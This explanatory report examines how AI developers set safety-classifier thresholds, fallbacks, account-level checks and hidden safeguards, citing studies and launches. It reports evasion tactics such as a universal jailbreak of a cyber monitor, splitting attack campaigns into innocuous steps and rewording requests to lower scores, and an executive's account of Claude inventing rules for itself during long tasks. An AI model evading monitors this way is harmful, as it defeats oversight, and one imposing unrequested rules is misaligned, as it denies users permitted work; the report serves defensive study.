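A fallback inconveniences a harmless user less than a refusal does, so a developer can use it on much more traffic. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry at its launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). In a million sessions, that could mean nearly 50,000 fallbacks, compared with 500 refusals for the system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The comparison is rough because the filters cover different topics, but a filter that refused requests in 5% of sessions would be much harder to justify.

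When the filter fires, a harmful user loses the difference in capability between the two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of Fable 5's advantage in cyberattacks, provided the classifiers fire.

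In February 2026, OpenAI's fallback sent suspicious cyber traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, but the evidence is mixed on how much capability this denied attackers. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2-thinking, a version of the fallback model, completed 47%. But in challenges run by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.2-thinking did at least as well in all three categories, scoring 100% to GPT-5.3-Codex's 86% on network attacks and 80% to its 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular used different software to run the two models, which may partly explain these results. A developer that relies on fallback should check that the fallback model is weaker at the tasks the developer wants to withhold.

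Anthropic told users about these fallbacks from the start, but OpenAI did not at first notify all users. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that a test version of its command-line tool displayed a message when GPT-5.2 took over, and that other clients would do the same within days. Until then, a programmer using another client could get worse answers without being told why. OpenAI asked users to report mistaken rerouting through a feedback command, but people who don't know they have been rerouted are unlikely to report it.

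### Checks on accounts and checks on requests

Anthropic's fallback applied to the flagged request, while OpenAI's could affect an account. The account's owner then had to join Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's verification program, to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that the program would not suit everyone and said it planned to move "from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases".

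If its errors were random, the filter in the running example would wrongly flag someone who has ten harmless conversations a day roughly once every three weeks. A flag that affects only one conversation does this person little harm. If it restricts the account for a week while the person appeals, the same mistake affects about 70 conversations, most of which may have nothing to do with the flagged subject.

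A developer can reduce the damage that occasional false flags do to ordinary users by waiting for several flags before acting. If three flags within 30 days triggered a restriction, about 19% of users like this one would still reach the limit in that time. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, only about one in 2,000 would. Waiting does very little for professionals whose daily work resembles an attack, because their false flags are not random. If the filter flags a fifth of a penetration tester's conversations, a tester who has ten conversations a day will reach three flags by the second day.

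OpenAI calls account enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool". It is even coarser when a company builds a product on OpenAI's models and thousands of customers share one account, because a restriction aimed at one customer could affect all the others. OpenAI therefore planned to let such companies tag their traffic with an identifier for each customer, so that it could restrict one customer alone.

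The advantage of account-level checks is that they can reveal a pattern across requests. OpenAI concluded from its analysis of serious cyberattacks that the risk is best assessed over whole campaigns, and warned that an attacker could split a campaign into steps that each look low-risk. A check that considers one request at a time may pass every step.

Counting flags by account can also help a developer notice repeated attempts to get past a filter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's cyber monitor. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests. An attacker who needs dozens of tries may set off dozens of flags. OpenAI gave account-level detection as one reason for launching the model even though testers had found universal jailbreaks. Request-level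 checks make sense for deciding how to handle the next question, but a developer that stopped using account histories altogether would lose some protection against persistent attackers.

### Visible and hidden action

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. It applied to requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, in which Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would not be visible and that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". (Some press reports described it as a secret switch to a weaker model, which is wrong.)

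Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The rest of the original passage, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the possible methods: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations to steer its behaviour, or giving it a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

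The backlash began within hours of the launch on June 9, and Anthropic withdrew the hidden version within about two days. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company "ship quickly with very few false positives". Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

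The technical argument for hiding the notice is sound but limited. An attacker who sees a notice learns which wordings set off the classifier and can keep changing a request until the notice disappears. To stop that, the developer needs a wider safety margin than it would if the attacker couldn't tell whether the classifier had fired. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic did warn that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

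But even if there are fewer false positives, they can do more harm when users don't know about them. Someone who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request, use another model or complain. If the model deliberately weakens an answer without notice, a researcher may build on it and blame her own idea when the experiment fails. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research "without telling the user", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. The article also reports that researchers worried about paying for work the model had not done properly.

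Hiding the action also makes the claim of few false positives hard to check, because users who don't know about a flag cannot report it as a mistake. The 0.03% was an estimate of all affected traffic, so false flags could not exceed it if the estimate was right, but Anthropic did not say how many of the flags it expected to be correct. A low average can also conceal a high rate for a few organizations. If the affected organizations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. Large AI companies probably produce a disproportionately large share of traffic, which would lower that figure, but their researchers would still encounter the safeguard far more often than the average suggests.

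Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the new visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic kept the restriction and made its action visible, which does not settle these objections. Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and software connected directly to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also defended the restriction on national-security grounds, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimize their chips.

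Users made a new wave of complaints in November 2026, accusing Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied this and attributed some of the trouble to excessive caution. He said that during long tasks, Claude makes up rules for itself and keeps following them after they stop being useful, and that the same behaviour appeared in Opus 5.5 and in Anthropic's internal work.

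His explanation may well be right, but users can do little to check it. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that some users had questioned Claude about its motives. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, replied that this proves nothing, because a chatbot will almost always apologize, even for a correct decision. He also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI, and pointed to its admission that it had limited Fable 5.2's ability to do research that could speed up AI development.

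## Choosing the threshold

After deciding what a flag will trigger, a developer has to choose how suspicious a conversation must look before the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones. Developers can weigh the two errors by assigning a cost to each, or they can use the error rates alone. Four rules are common. In the formulas, C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN is the cost of a false negative.

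| Rule | Choose the threshold that | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Least expected cost** | minimizes prevalence × (1 − recall) × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × C_FP | Both costs, the prevalence and both error rates |
| **Youden index** | maximizes recall − false-positive rate | Both error rates |
| **False-positive budget** | maximizes recall while the false-positive rate is at most *b* | A large sample of harmless traffic |
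| **Minimum recall** | minimizes the false-positive rate while recall is at least *r* | Harmful examples that resemble real ones |

### Least expected cost

Suppose a conversation has probability *q* of being harmful. If the filter flags it, the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the conversation is harmless. If the filter lets it through, the expected cost is q × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when q × C_FN ≥ (1 − q) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

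q ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If both errors are equally bad, the filter should flag at a probability of 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, it should flag at 0.01. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes setting the threshold this way for security alerts, instead of using a fixed value such as 0.5. When false positives are the worse error, the same method gives a threshold above 0.5. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. It treats a miss as half as bad as a false positive and gets a threshold of two thirds.

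The formula assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate for live traffic, which they often aren't. A second version separates what the classifier contributes from how common harm is. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more often that score occurs among harmful conversations than among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a conversation is harmful equal this ratio multiplied by the odds before anyone looked at it. With prevalence *p*, the filter should therefore flag when:

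likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

In the running example, 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio is 9,999 ÷ 10,000, or about 1. A score with a ratio of 1 is equally common among harmful and harmless conversations, so it gives no evidence either way. The rule would therefore block any conversation whose score is even slightly more common among harmful conversations than harmless ones.

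How much traffic that would stop depends on how the scores are spread, which the running example leaves open. Suppose they form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless and one for harmful conversations, just far enough apart to allow 95% recall at a 0.5% false-positive rate. The cost rule then gives these results for a day's million conversations:

| One miss costs as much as | Required likelihood ratio | Harmful conversations caught, of 100 | False flags |
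|---|---|---|---|
| **100 false alarms** | 100 | 85 | 700 |
| **1,000 false alarms** | 10 | 94 | 4,000 |
| **10,000 false alarms** | 1 | 98 | 17,400 |
| **100,000 false alarms** | 0.1 | 99.6 | 58,800 |
| **1,000,000 false alarms** | 0.01 | 99.9 | 154,000 |

If a miss is treated as at least 100,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the filter blocks even conversations that look more innocent than average. The threshold in the running example, which produces 5,000 false flags, would minimize total harm if a miss were about 1,400 times as harmful as a false alarm. A developer can calculate the ratio implied by any threshold it already uses, then ask whether anyone would defend that ratio.

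### What to count as a cost

C_FN should include only the harm that a miss adds. Comparing the full damage of a catastrophe with the annoyance of a false alarm makes the ratio too high. Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage, one missed conversation raises its probability by one in a million, and a false alarm costs a user $1. The miss then costs $10,000 on average. If the attacker could get nine tenths of that help from a textbook or another model, the miss costs only $1,000, and the false flags in the table above fall from 17,400 to 4,000 a day.

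Anthropic's published reasoning follows this principle, which is why a jailbreak that only helps a model rediscover Log4Shell now rates zero on its draft scale. Anthropic also lowers the score if the attacker needs expertise to tell the model's good outputs from its bad ones. It justified its broad biology block on Fable 5 by citing capabilities that malicious actors "could not find anywhere else".

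A flag also has to prevent harm to be useful. If an attacker gets a refusal, rewords the question and succeeds ten minutes later, the first flag has prevented very little harm. Skilled attackers are the most likely to do this and probably the most dangerous, so multiplying the number of attacks caught by the full harm of an attack overstates how much harm the filter prevents.

False positives can also do serious harm. Anthropic acknowledges security researchers' long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. If a filter stops a defender from finding a flaw, the flaw may stay open for someone else to exploit, and C_FP then includes some of the same kind of damage as C_FN. C_FP also depends on what the flag triggers, since a fallback disrupts a harmless user less than a refusal.

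Even when the right harms are listed, nobody can measure them precisely, and small changes in a guess can move the threshold a long way. When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, doubling the estimated harm of a miss roughly halves the probability at which the filter should act. In the bell-curve example, raising the ratio of the two harms from 10,000 to 20,000 adds about 8,400 false flags a day and catches about four more harmful conversations a week. Two careful people could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about how much one conversation contributes to a biological attack, which in this example is the difference between 700 and 17,400 false flags a day.

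The best threshold is more sensitive to costs in some systems than in others. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) examines when software that monitors a stream of data should call a language model. With the cost of a miss fixed at 100 and the cost of a call varied from 0.01 to 100, the best threshold for the simplest trigger stayed stable across two orders of magnitude. But for a trigger that accumulates small changes over time, the best threshold rose from 4.79 to 10.0 when the cost of a call doubled from 5 to 10. Moving a threshold has little effect if few cases lie between the old and new values, so a developer has to check how many do in its own traffic.

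The sensible way to check is to try a range of cost ratios. The kidney study fixed seven ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which prevents researchers from picking the one that makes their system look best. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), on documents that attackers plant for a language model to retrieve, calls the ratio "a governance input" and illustrates it at 1, 5, 10 and 20. The phrase is apt because a classifier can estimate how likely harm is but cannot learn from its training data how much an organization should be willing to give up to avoid it. For dangerous biology, the range would have to be far wider than in either study.

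*Ranking Is Not Deciding* also includes a third option for the filter, sending a doubtful item for adjudication at a separate cost. When harm is rare, nearly all flagged items are harmless, so adjudication is better than blocking roughly whenever it costs less than a false alarm, provided the adjudicator is correct.

### The Youden index

The Youden index is recall minus the false-positive rate. For the running example it is 0.95 − 0.005, or 0.945. A developer can maximize it without estimating how bad each kind of error is. The proportion of harmful examples in the test set doesn't affect the result, because recall is measured only on harmful examples and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. This makes the index convenient for comparing classifiers in the laboratory.

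Using the Youden threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the formula for expected cost, recall and the false-positive rate have equal weight only when p × C_FN equals (1 − p) × C_FP. The Youden threshold therefore minimizes expected cost only if a miss is (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 1 if half of live traffic is harmful, and 9,999 if 1 conversation in 10,000 is. In the bell-curve example, a developer that chose the Youden threshold to avoid taking a position on costs would falsely flag 17,400 conversations a day.

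Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) call the Youden threshold "optimal" in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, but it is optimal only for that cost ratio. They trained three toxicity classifiers and compared this threshold with a "pessimistic" one, set at the lowest score of any harmful example in their test set. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, so readers can work out the number of false positives from the reported precision.

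| Model and threshold rule | Threshold | Recall | False positives among 100 harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT, Youden** | 0.48 | 86% | 6 |
| **BERT, pessimistic** | 0.13 | 100% | 59 |
| **GPT-2, Youden** | 0.37 | 85% | 25 |
| **GPT-2, pessimistic** | 0.15 | 100% | 83 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, both rules** | 0.80 | 100% | 3 |

The rule for choosing a threshold matters less when the classifier is better. Catching the last 14 harmful texts with the BERT classifier meant flagging 53 more harmless ones. The choice of rule made no difference for the much larger Llama classifier, because one threshold separated harmful from harmless texts almost perfectly.

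### Minimum recall and false-positive budgets

The pessimistic threshold is a minimum-recall rule with the minimum set at 100%. Rules of this kind have the advantage of stating what protection the filter is supposed to give. They suit a developer that has promised to stop a certain share of attacks, and they need no estimate of prevalence. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5's cyber filter in June 2026 had a result of this type: Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocked the technique found by Amazon's researchers in over 99% of cases. (It does not say whether it had set 99% as a target.)

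The rule places no limit on false positives, and the last few points of recall usually add the most. In the bell-curve example, raising recall from 98% to 99.6% more than triples the false flags. The recall estimate is also only as reliable as the harmful examples used to set the threshold. The 100% recall that Kezins and colleagues report was guaranteed, because they measured it on the same texts they used to set the threshold. When they ran their classifiers on the larger set of 10,000 harmful texts from the same source, each gave some texts scores far below its pessimistic threshold, as low as 0.002 to 0.070. Even on fresh examples, catching 100 out of 100 would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

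*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) limits a different quantity, the share of harmful items among those that the system lets through. This limit may be easier to explain to an executive, but it works badly for rare harms. In the running example, about 1 in 200,000 conversations that pass the filter is harmful. Without the filter, the share would be 1 in 10,000, so a developer could meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 even with the filter switched off.

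A false-positive budget instead limits the share of harmless traffic that the filter flags. To apply a budget of 0.5%, the developer scores a large sample of harmless traffic and sets the threshold so that only the top 0.5% of scores exceed it. Harmless traffic is plentiful, so this is the easiest of the four rules to follow. The burden on users is predictable, and so is the workload if people review the flags. Researchers can also compare classifiers fairly by giving each the same budget and seeing which catches more of the harmful traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

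However, the budget does not depend on the danger. If harmful conversations became a hundred times more common, or a new model could give far more dangerous help, the threshold would stay the same. Two filters can also fit the same budget when one catches 95% of harmful conversations and the other 30%. A developer that uses a budget therefore needs to check recall separately, and raise the budget or improve the classifier if recall is too low.

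### How Google DeepMind weighted the errors

The best-documented example of a major developer setting thresholds by weighting different types of error comes from the cyber probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini. They chose each threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

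It looks as if they considered a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times worse than a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and there are vastly more harmless conversations than harmful ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, weights of 50 and 5 imply that one miss costs about as much as 1,000 false alarms. (The real prevalence in Gemini's traffic may be quite different, and the implied ratio changes with it.)

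The team had begun with a weight of 1 for misses, which would imply a ratio of about 200 at the same prevalence. That version produced few false positives but missed too many attacks, so they raised the weight to 5. The error rates of the probe design they eventually selected moved as follows:

| Test data | Error | Miss weight of 1 | Miss weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary short prompts** | False positives | 0.21% | 0.7% |
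| **Harmless security questions** | False positives | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| **Short attack prompts** | Misses | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| **Attacks spread over several turns** | Misses | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| **Attacks disguised by another model** | Misses | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The change roughly halved the misses on plain attacks and more than tripled the false positives in both harmless groups. Some of the difference may be due to chance in training, because the team trained each design 100 times and also used the weights to pick the best version.

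The team first set the weights by guessing about values, then revised them after looking at the errors they produced. Most developers would probably use a cost rule this way, which is fine as long as they say so, as this team did. The team also tried a hard limit on false positives, similar to a budget, but dropped it because the metric jumped abruptly at the limit, which they found confusing.

This scheme disadvantages people who work in security the most. Kramár and colleagues accept occasional false positives on harmless security questions and therefore give these errors a low weight of 2. They set the thresholds on validation data that contained ordinary prompts and short attacks but no harmless security questions, so the weight affected how they scored the finished probes but not where they put the threshold. With the final weights, harmless security questions were flagged at nearly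 ten times the rate of ordinary short prompts.

### The safety margin

Anthropic explains its choice of threshold in terms of a safety margin rather than costs. The filter deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic expected the much wider margin on Fable 5's cyber filter to frustrate users, but accepted this to make the model's other capabilities widely available.

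The cost rule produces a safety margin whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. With a cost ratio of 1,400, the filter should flag every conversation with at least a 0.07% probability of harm. The margin is the range from 0.07% to 50%, where the filter blocks conversations even though each is probably harmless. A wider margin corresponds to a higher cost ratio, a bigger false-positive budget or a stricter minimum recall. Anthropic hasn't published any of these numbers for Fable 5's margin, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless requests the company is willing to block to stop one harmful request.

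The margin is also meant to catch harmful requests that attackers have reworded to lower their scores. The cost formula leaves this out because it treats those scores as given. Suppose an openly harmful request scores 0.6 and rewording lowers its score to 0.1. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would miss the reworded request, but one with a threshold of 0.05 would still stop it. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks are narrow and get only as far as the margin, where the model gives help that is very unlikely to be dangerous. By the company's own assessment, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were of this minor kind. However, a margin of any width does little against a universal jailbreak that makes the most harmful requests look clearly safe.

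In biology, the margin was at first so wide that it covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic says it chose this because misuse could be catastrophic and because the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The second reason uses a different comparison from the one in the cost formula. Biologists lost little from the broad filter compared with having no access to Fable 5, but a lot compared with having a more precise filter. The argument is reasonable shortly after launch but gets weaker the longer the broad filter stays in place.

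A developer can narrow a margin by raising the threshold, but this also lets some harmful requests through. Training a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests can narrow it without doing so. Anthropic's August update to the biology filter relied on retraining, along with the new rules.

### Default thresholds

Many users of open guard models leave the threshold at 0.5. That is the best threshold if the model's probabilities are accurate and blocking harmless content is as bad as missing harmful content. Neither condition is likely to hold for a safety filter.

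*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this default matters, using prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It scored models by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 at a threshold of around 0.1, and their scores fell as the threshold rose. A developer using 0.5 would have missed harmful material that these models could detect.

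This result supports testing the threshold, but it does not make 0.1 a better default, because F1 depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, which was far higher here than in live traffic. The low optimum does suggest that the models' scores were too low, and that many harmful items were scored as quite safe. When scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is always half of that F1. If 40% of the items are harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.57, so the best threshold for accurate probabilities would be at least 0.28, well above 0.1.

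The threshold made hardly any difference for Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model that the team had only instructed to classify text and that tended to flag too much at every setting. Tasawong and colleagues also found that when their annotators disagreed about a culturally sensitive item, the models they examined usually scored it as clearly safe or clearly harmful. If nearly all of a classifier's scores are close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes very few decisions, and the developer needs different instructions or a different classifier.

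### Who sets the threshold

The developer normally keeps control of the threshold for biological and cyber misuse. For example, Anthropic's customers can't use a setting to reduce the safety margin on Fable 5. Several companies let customers choose the threshold for offensive or other sensitive content.

Google's *Safety settings* describes the filters in the Gemini API, which lets programmers connect their software to the model. Customers can adjust the filters for five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. They can turn each filter off or set it to block content whose probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or at least low. Google suggests that someone writing dialogue for a video game might allow more content rated as dangerous. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on.

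These adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google says the models themselves are safe enough. Customers who never open the settings therefore rely on the model's training and the fixed protections. Strict settings, however, can block harmless requests. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the company's cloud platform, includes sample code that asks the model for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the sample output, the harassment filter, set to its strictest level, blocks the answer and gives it a harassment probability of 0.72.

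The services also differ in what their levels measure. Under the cost rule, a filter's threshold should depend on both how likely harm is and how bad it would be, since a 10% chance of severe harm can matter more than a 90% chance of an insult. The Gemini API blocks content based on probability alone, and Google warns that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still be severe. On its cloud platform, Google scores both and by default blocks an answer if either score reaches the chosen level. This catches severe content that the probability score would miss, but it doesn't combine the two scores into an expected harm.

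Microsoft grades content by severity in four main categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A customer who chooses "low" blocks everything of low severity and above, while "high" blocks only the most severe content. But Microsoft's documentation labels "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, which contradicts its own descriptions of the settings. A customer who wanted a strict filter and trusted the labels would get the loosest one short of turning it off. Microsoft says the default is medium for text models and low, which is stricter, for image models. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* adds that customers can adjust the filters for prompts and answers separately, so they could, for example, accept violent language from users but not from the model.

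Open guard models give operators the most control. Some provide ready-made modes instead of a numeric threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). This is easier to understand than a choice between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, but it offers only two settings, and the model's makers decide what counts as controversial.

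Customers often know better than the developer how much a false positive hurts them, and a game studio or a hospital may also know better which content is acceptable. That is a good reason to let them adjust a filter for violence or sexual language, but a much weaker one when the harm would fall on strangers. A company that sells a biology assistant loses business with every false positive but would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a biological attack, so it has an incentive to choose a looser threshold than the public would want. A developer faces some of the same pressure, since it also earns money from the requests it lets through.

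## Testing whether the threshold holds on real traffic

A threshold that meets a 0.5% false-positive budget on a test collection will give the same rate on live traffic only if harmless conversations score about the same there. If they score even slightly higher, many more of them can cross the threshold. In the bell-curve version of the running example, if live harmless scores run half a standard deviation higher than the test scores, the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1.9%, and false flags rise from 5,000 a day to about 19,000.

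Test prompts are often short questions in English, while users in live traffic paste in contracts and log files, mix languages, and return to the same project for weeks. A long document is more likely to contain an innocent phrase that looks alarming, and a classifier trained on little Tagalog may score Tagalog text unpredictably. Topics also change. When a serious software flaw makes the news, thousands of administrators may ask on the same day how it works.

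### Many checks in one session

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and correcting its own mistakes. If the filter checks every step, a small error rate per check adds up. With a 0.1% false-positive rate and independent errors, a harmless session of 100 checks has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999^100). At the running example's rate of 0.5%, the chance is about 39%.

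Real checks are not independent, because the steps of a session share a subject and often much of the same text. If a file of old malware reports sets off the classifier once, it will probably do so again when the agent rereads it, so false flags cluster within sessions. Suppose the 0.1% average comes entirely from 1% of sessions, in which a tenth of the checks raise a false flag. The filter then interrupts about 1% of sessions instead of 9.5%, but those sessions get about ten flags each, and some users may be unable to finish the job.

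Both cases have the same error rate per check, so a developer can't use that rate alone to predict how many sessions the filter will interrupt. The developer has to run whole sessions through the filter and count how many it interrupts.

### Thresholds moved to new traffic

*Beyond AUROC* tested whether a false-positive budget holds for real users. The paper used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set thresholds that would flag 5% of harmless prompts. It then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts. Four of the detectors use a language model's internal signals, and a fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable the wording is. The paper tested each detector with four open language models.

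MTK, a detector that compares a prompt with stored harmful and harmless examples, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 5%. Setting a threshold on only 200 prompts could by chance produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. MTK produced fewer false positives when the team set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, so the kind of prompt used to set the threshold mattered more than the number. One likely cause is that MTK and the linear probe had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts.

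Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rates back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. These are the results for the language model Llama-2:

| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MTK** | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| **Linear probe** | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
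| **GradSafe** | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| **HiddenDetect** | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| **Windowed perplexity** | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

On real users' prompts, MTK could catch 96.5% of attacks or hold its false-positive rate to 5%, but not both. A developer that tested it only on curated prompts would have believed it could do both.

A small error in the threshold can also matter a great deal for attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The study covers research detectors, not deployed filters. An automatic process labelled the WildChat prompts, so some of the apparent false positives there may be correct flags.

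A guardrail for e-mail agents failed similarly. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, which flags replies that closely copy the records an agent has retrieved. Such copying can spread a malicious instruction from one agent to the next. For each of two language models, Xiao set a threshold that allowed at most three false alerts on 192 harmless replies, and it produced none. On 192 new replies from each model, the guardrail wrongly flagged 15 of gpt-6-luna's (7.8%) and 69 of gpt-6.1-sol's (35.9%). With Xiao's stricter thresholds, it also caught only 1 of 19 replies that passed on a working malicious instruction, compared with 11 at the default setting.

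The new replies covered the same four kinds of task, but Xiao had changed the wording of the requests and the format of the records, so the experiment can't show which change caused the false alerts. An earlier run that kept the same templates produced no false alerts. Half of the tasks required quoting a record or reusing a template, which is probably far more copying than ordinary e-mail involves, so the 7.8% and 35.9% figures are not estimates for a real mailbox.

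Resetting the threshold on the new traffic often repairs the false-positive rate. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) covers detectors for images combined with text. Thresholds carried over from one dataset to another missed a 5% target in 9 of 16 set-ups for one model and 11 of 16 for another, with false-positive rates as high as 79%. Thresholds reset on harmless examples from the new dataset met the study's criterion every time, though the researchers do not claim this would hold for later data. *SpecGuard* (2026), on detecting hidden triggers planted in a model, reports that the detector could still pick out triggered prompts in chat, maths, code and summarizing, but its normal range of scores differed between these tasks.

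A detector that learns only from harmless text is especially prone to false alarms on new topics, because it scores anything unfamiliar as suspicious. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested such a detector on two collections of harmless text that were not in its training data. It wrongly flagged between 12% and 92% of the text, depending on the language model. After the team adjusted the scores using 1% of the new harmless data and 1% of the harmful data, it wrongly flagged at most 4.1%.

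### When the probabilities have to be right

A false-positive budget or a minimum recall needs only a good ranking, because the developer can move the threshold until the rate is right. The cost rule also needs accurate probabilities, since it tells the developer to flag at a particular probability of harm. Expected calibration error, the weighted average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, measures how accurate they are. For example, suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions on a test set:

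| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50–70%** | 100 | 60% | 58% | 2 points | 0.2 |
| **70–90%** | 200 | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 1.2 |
| **90–100%** | 700 | 98% | 90% | 8 points | 5.6 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 7 points. The classifier is also wrong with more than 90% confidence in 70 of the 1,000 cases, and a developer can't catch those by sending only uncertain cases for a second look.

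When harm is rare, a classifier can have a very low calibration error and still be useless. In the running example, one that confidently labeled every conversation harmless would have an error of only 0.01 points.

Classifiers that rank well may still give poor probabilities. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best on average at ranking harmful text above harmless text, but it had a calibration error of 13.8 points and made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard, the team's own model. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest calibration error, 8.75 points, and ranked slightly less well. (An independent comparison would be more convincing.)

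Calibration also varied with the kind of text. WildGuard, another strong classifier, had a calibration error of about 2 points on one set of model answers and 24 points on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. As with thresholds, a developer therefore can't assume that probabilities checked on one collection will hold on another.

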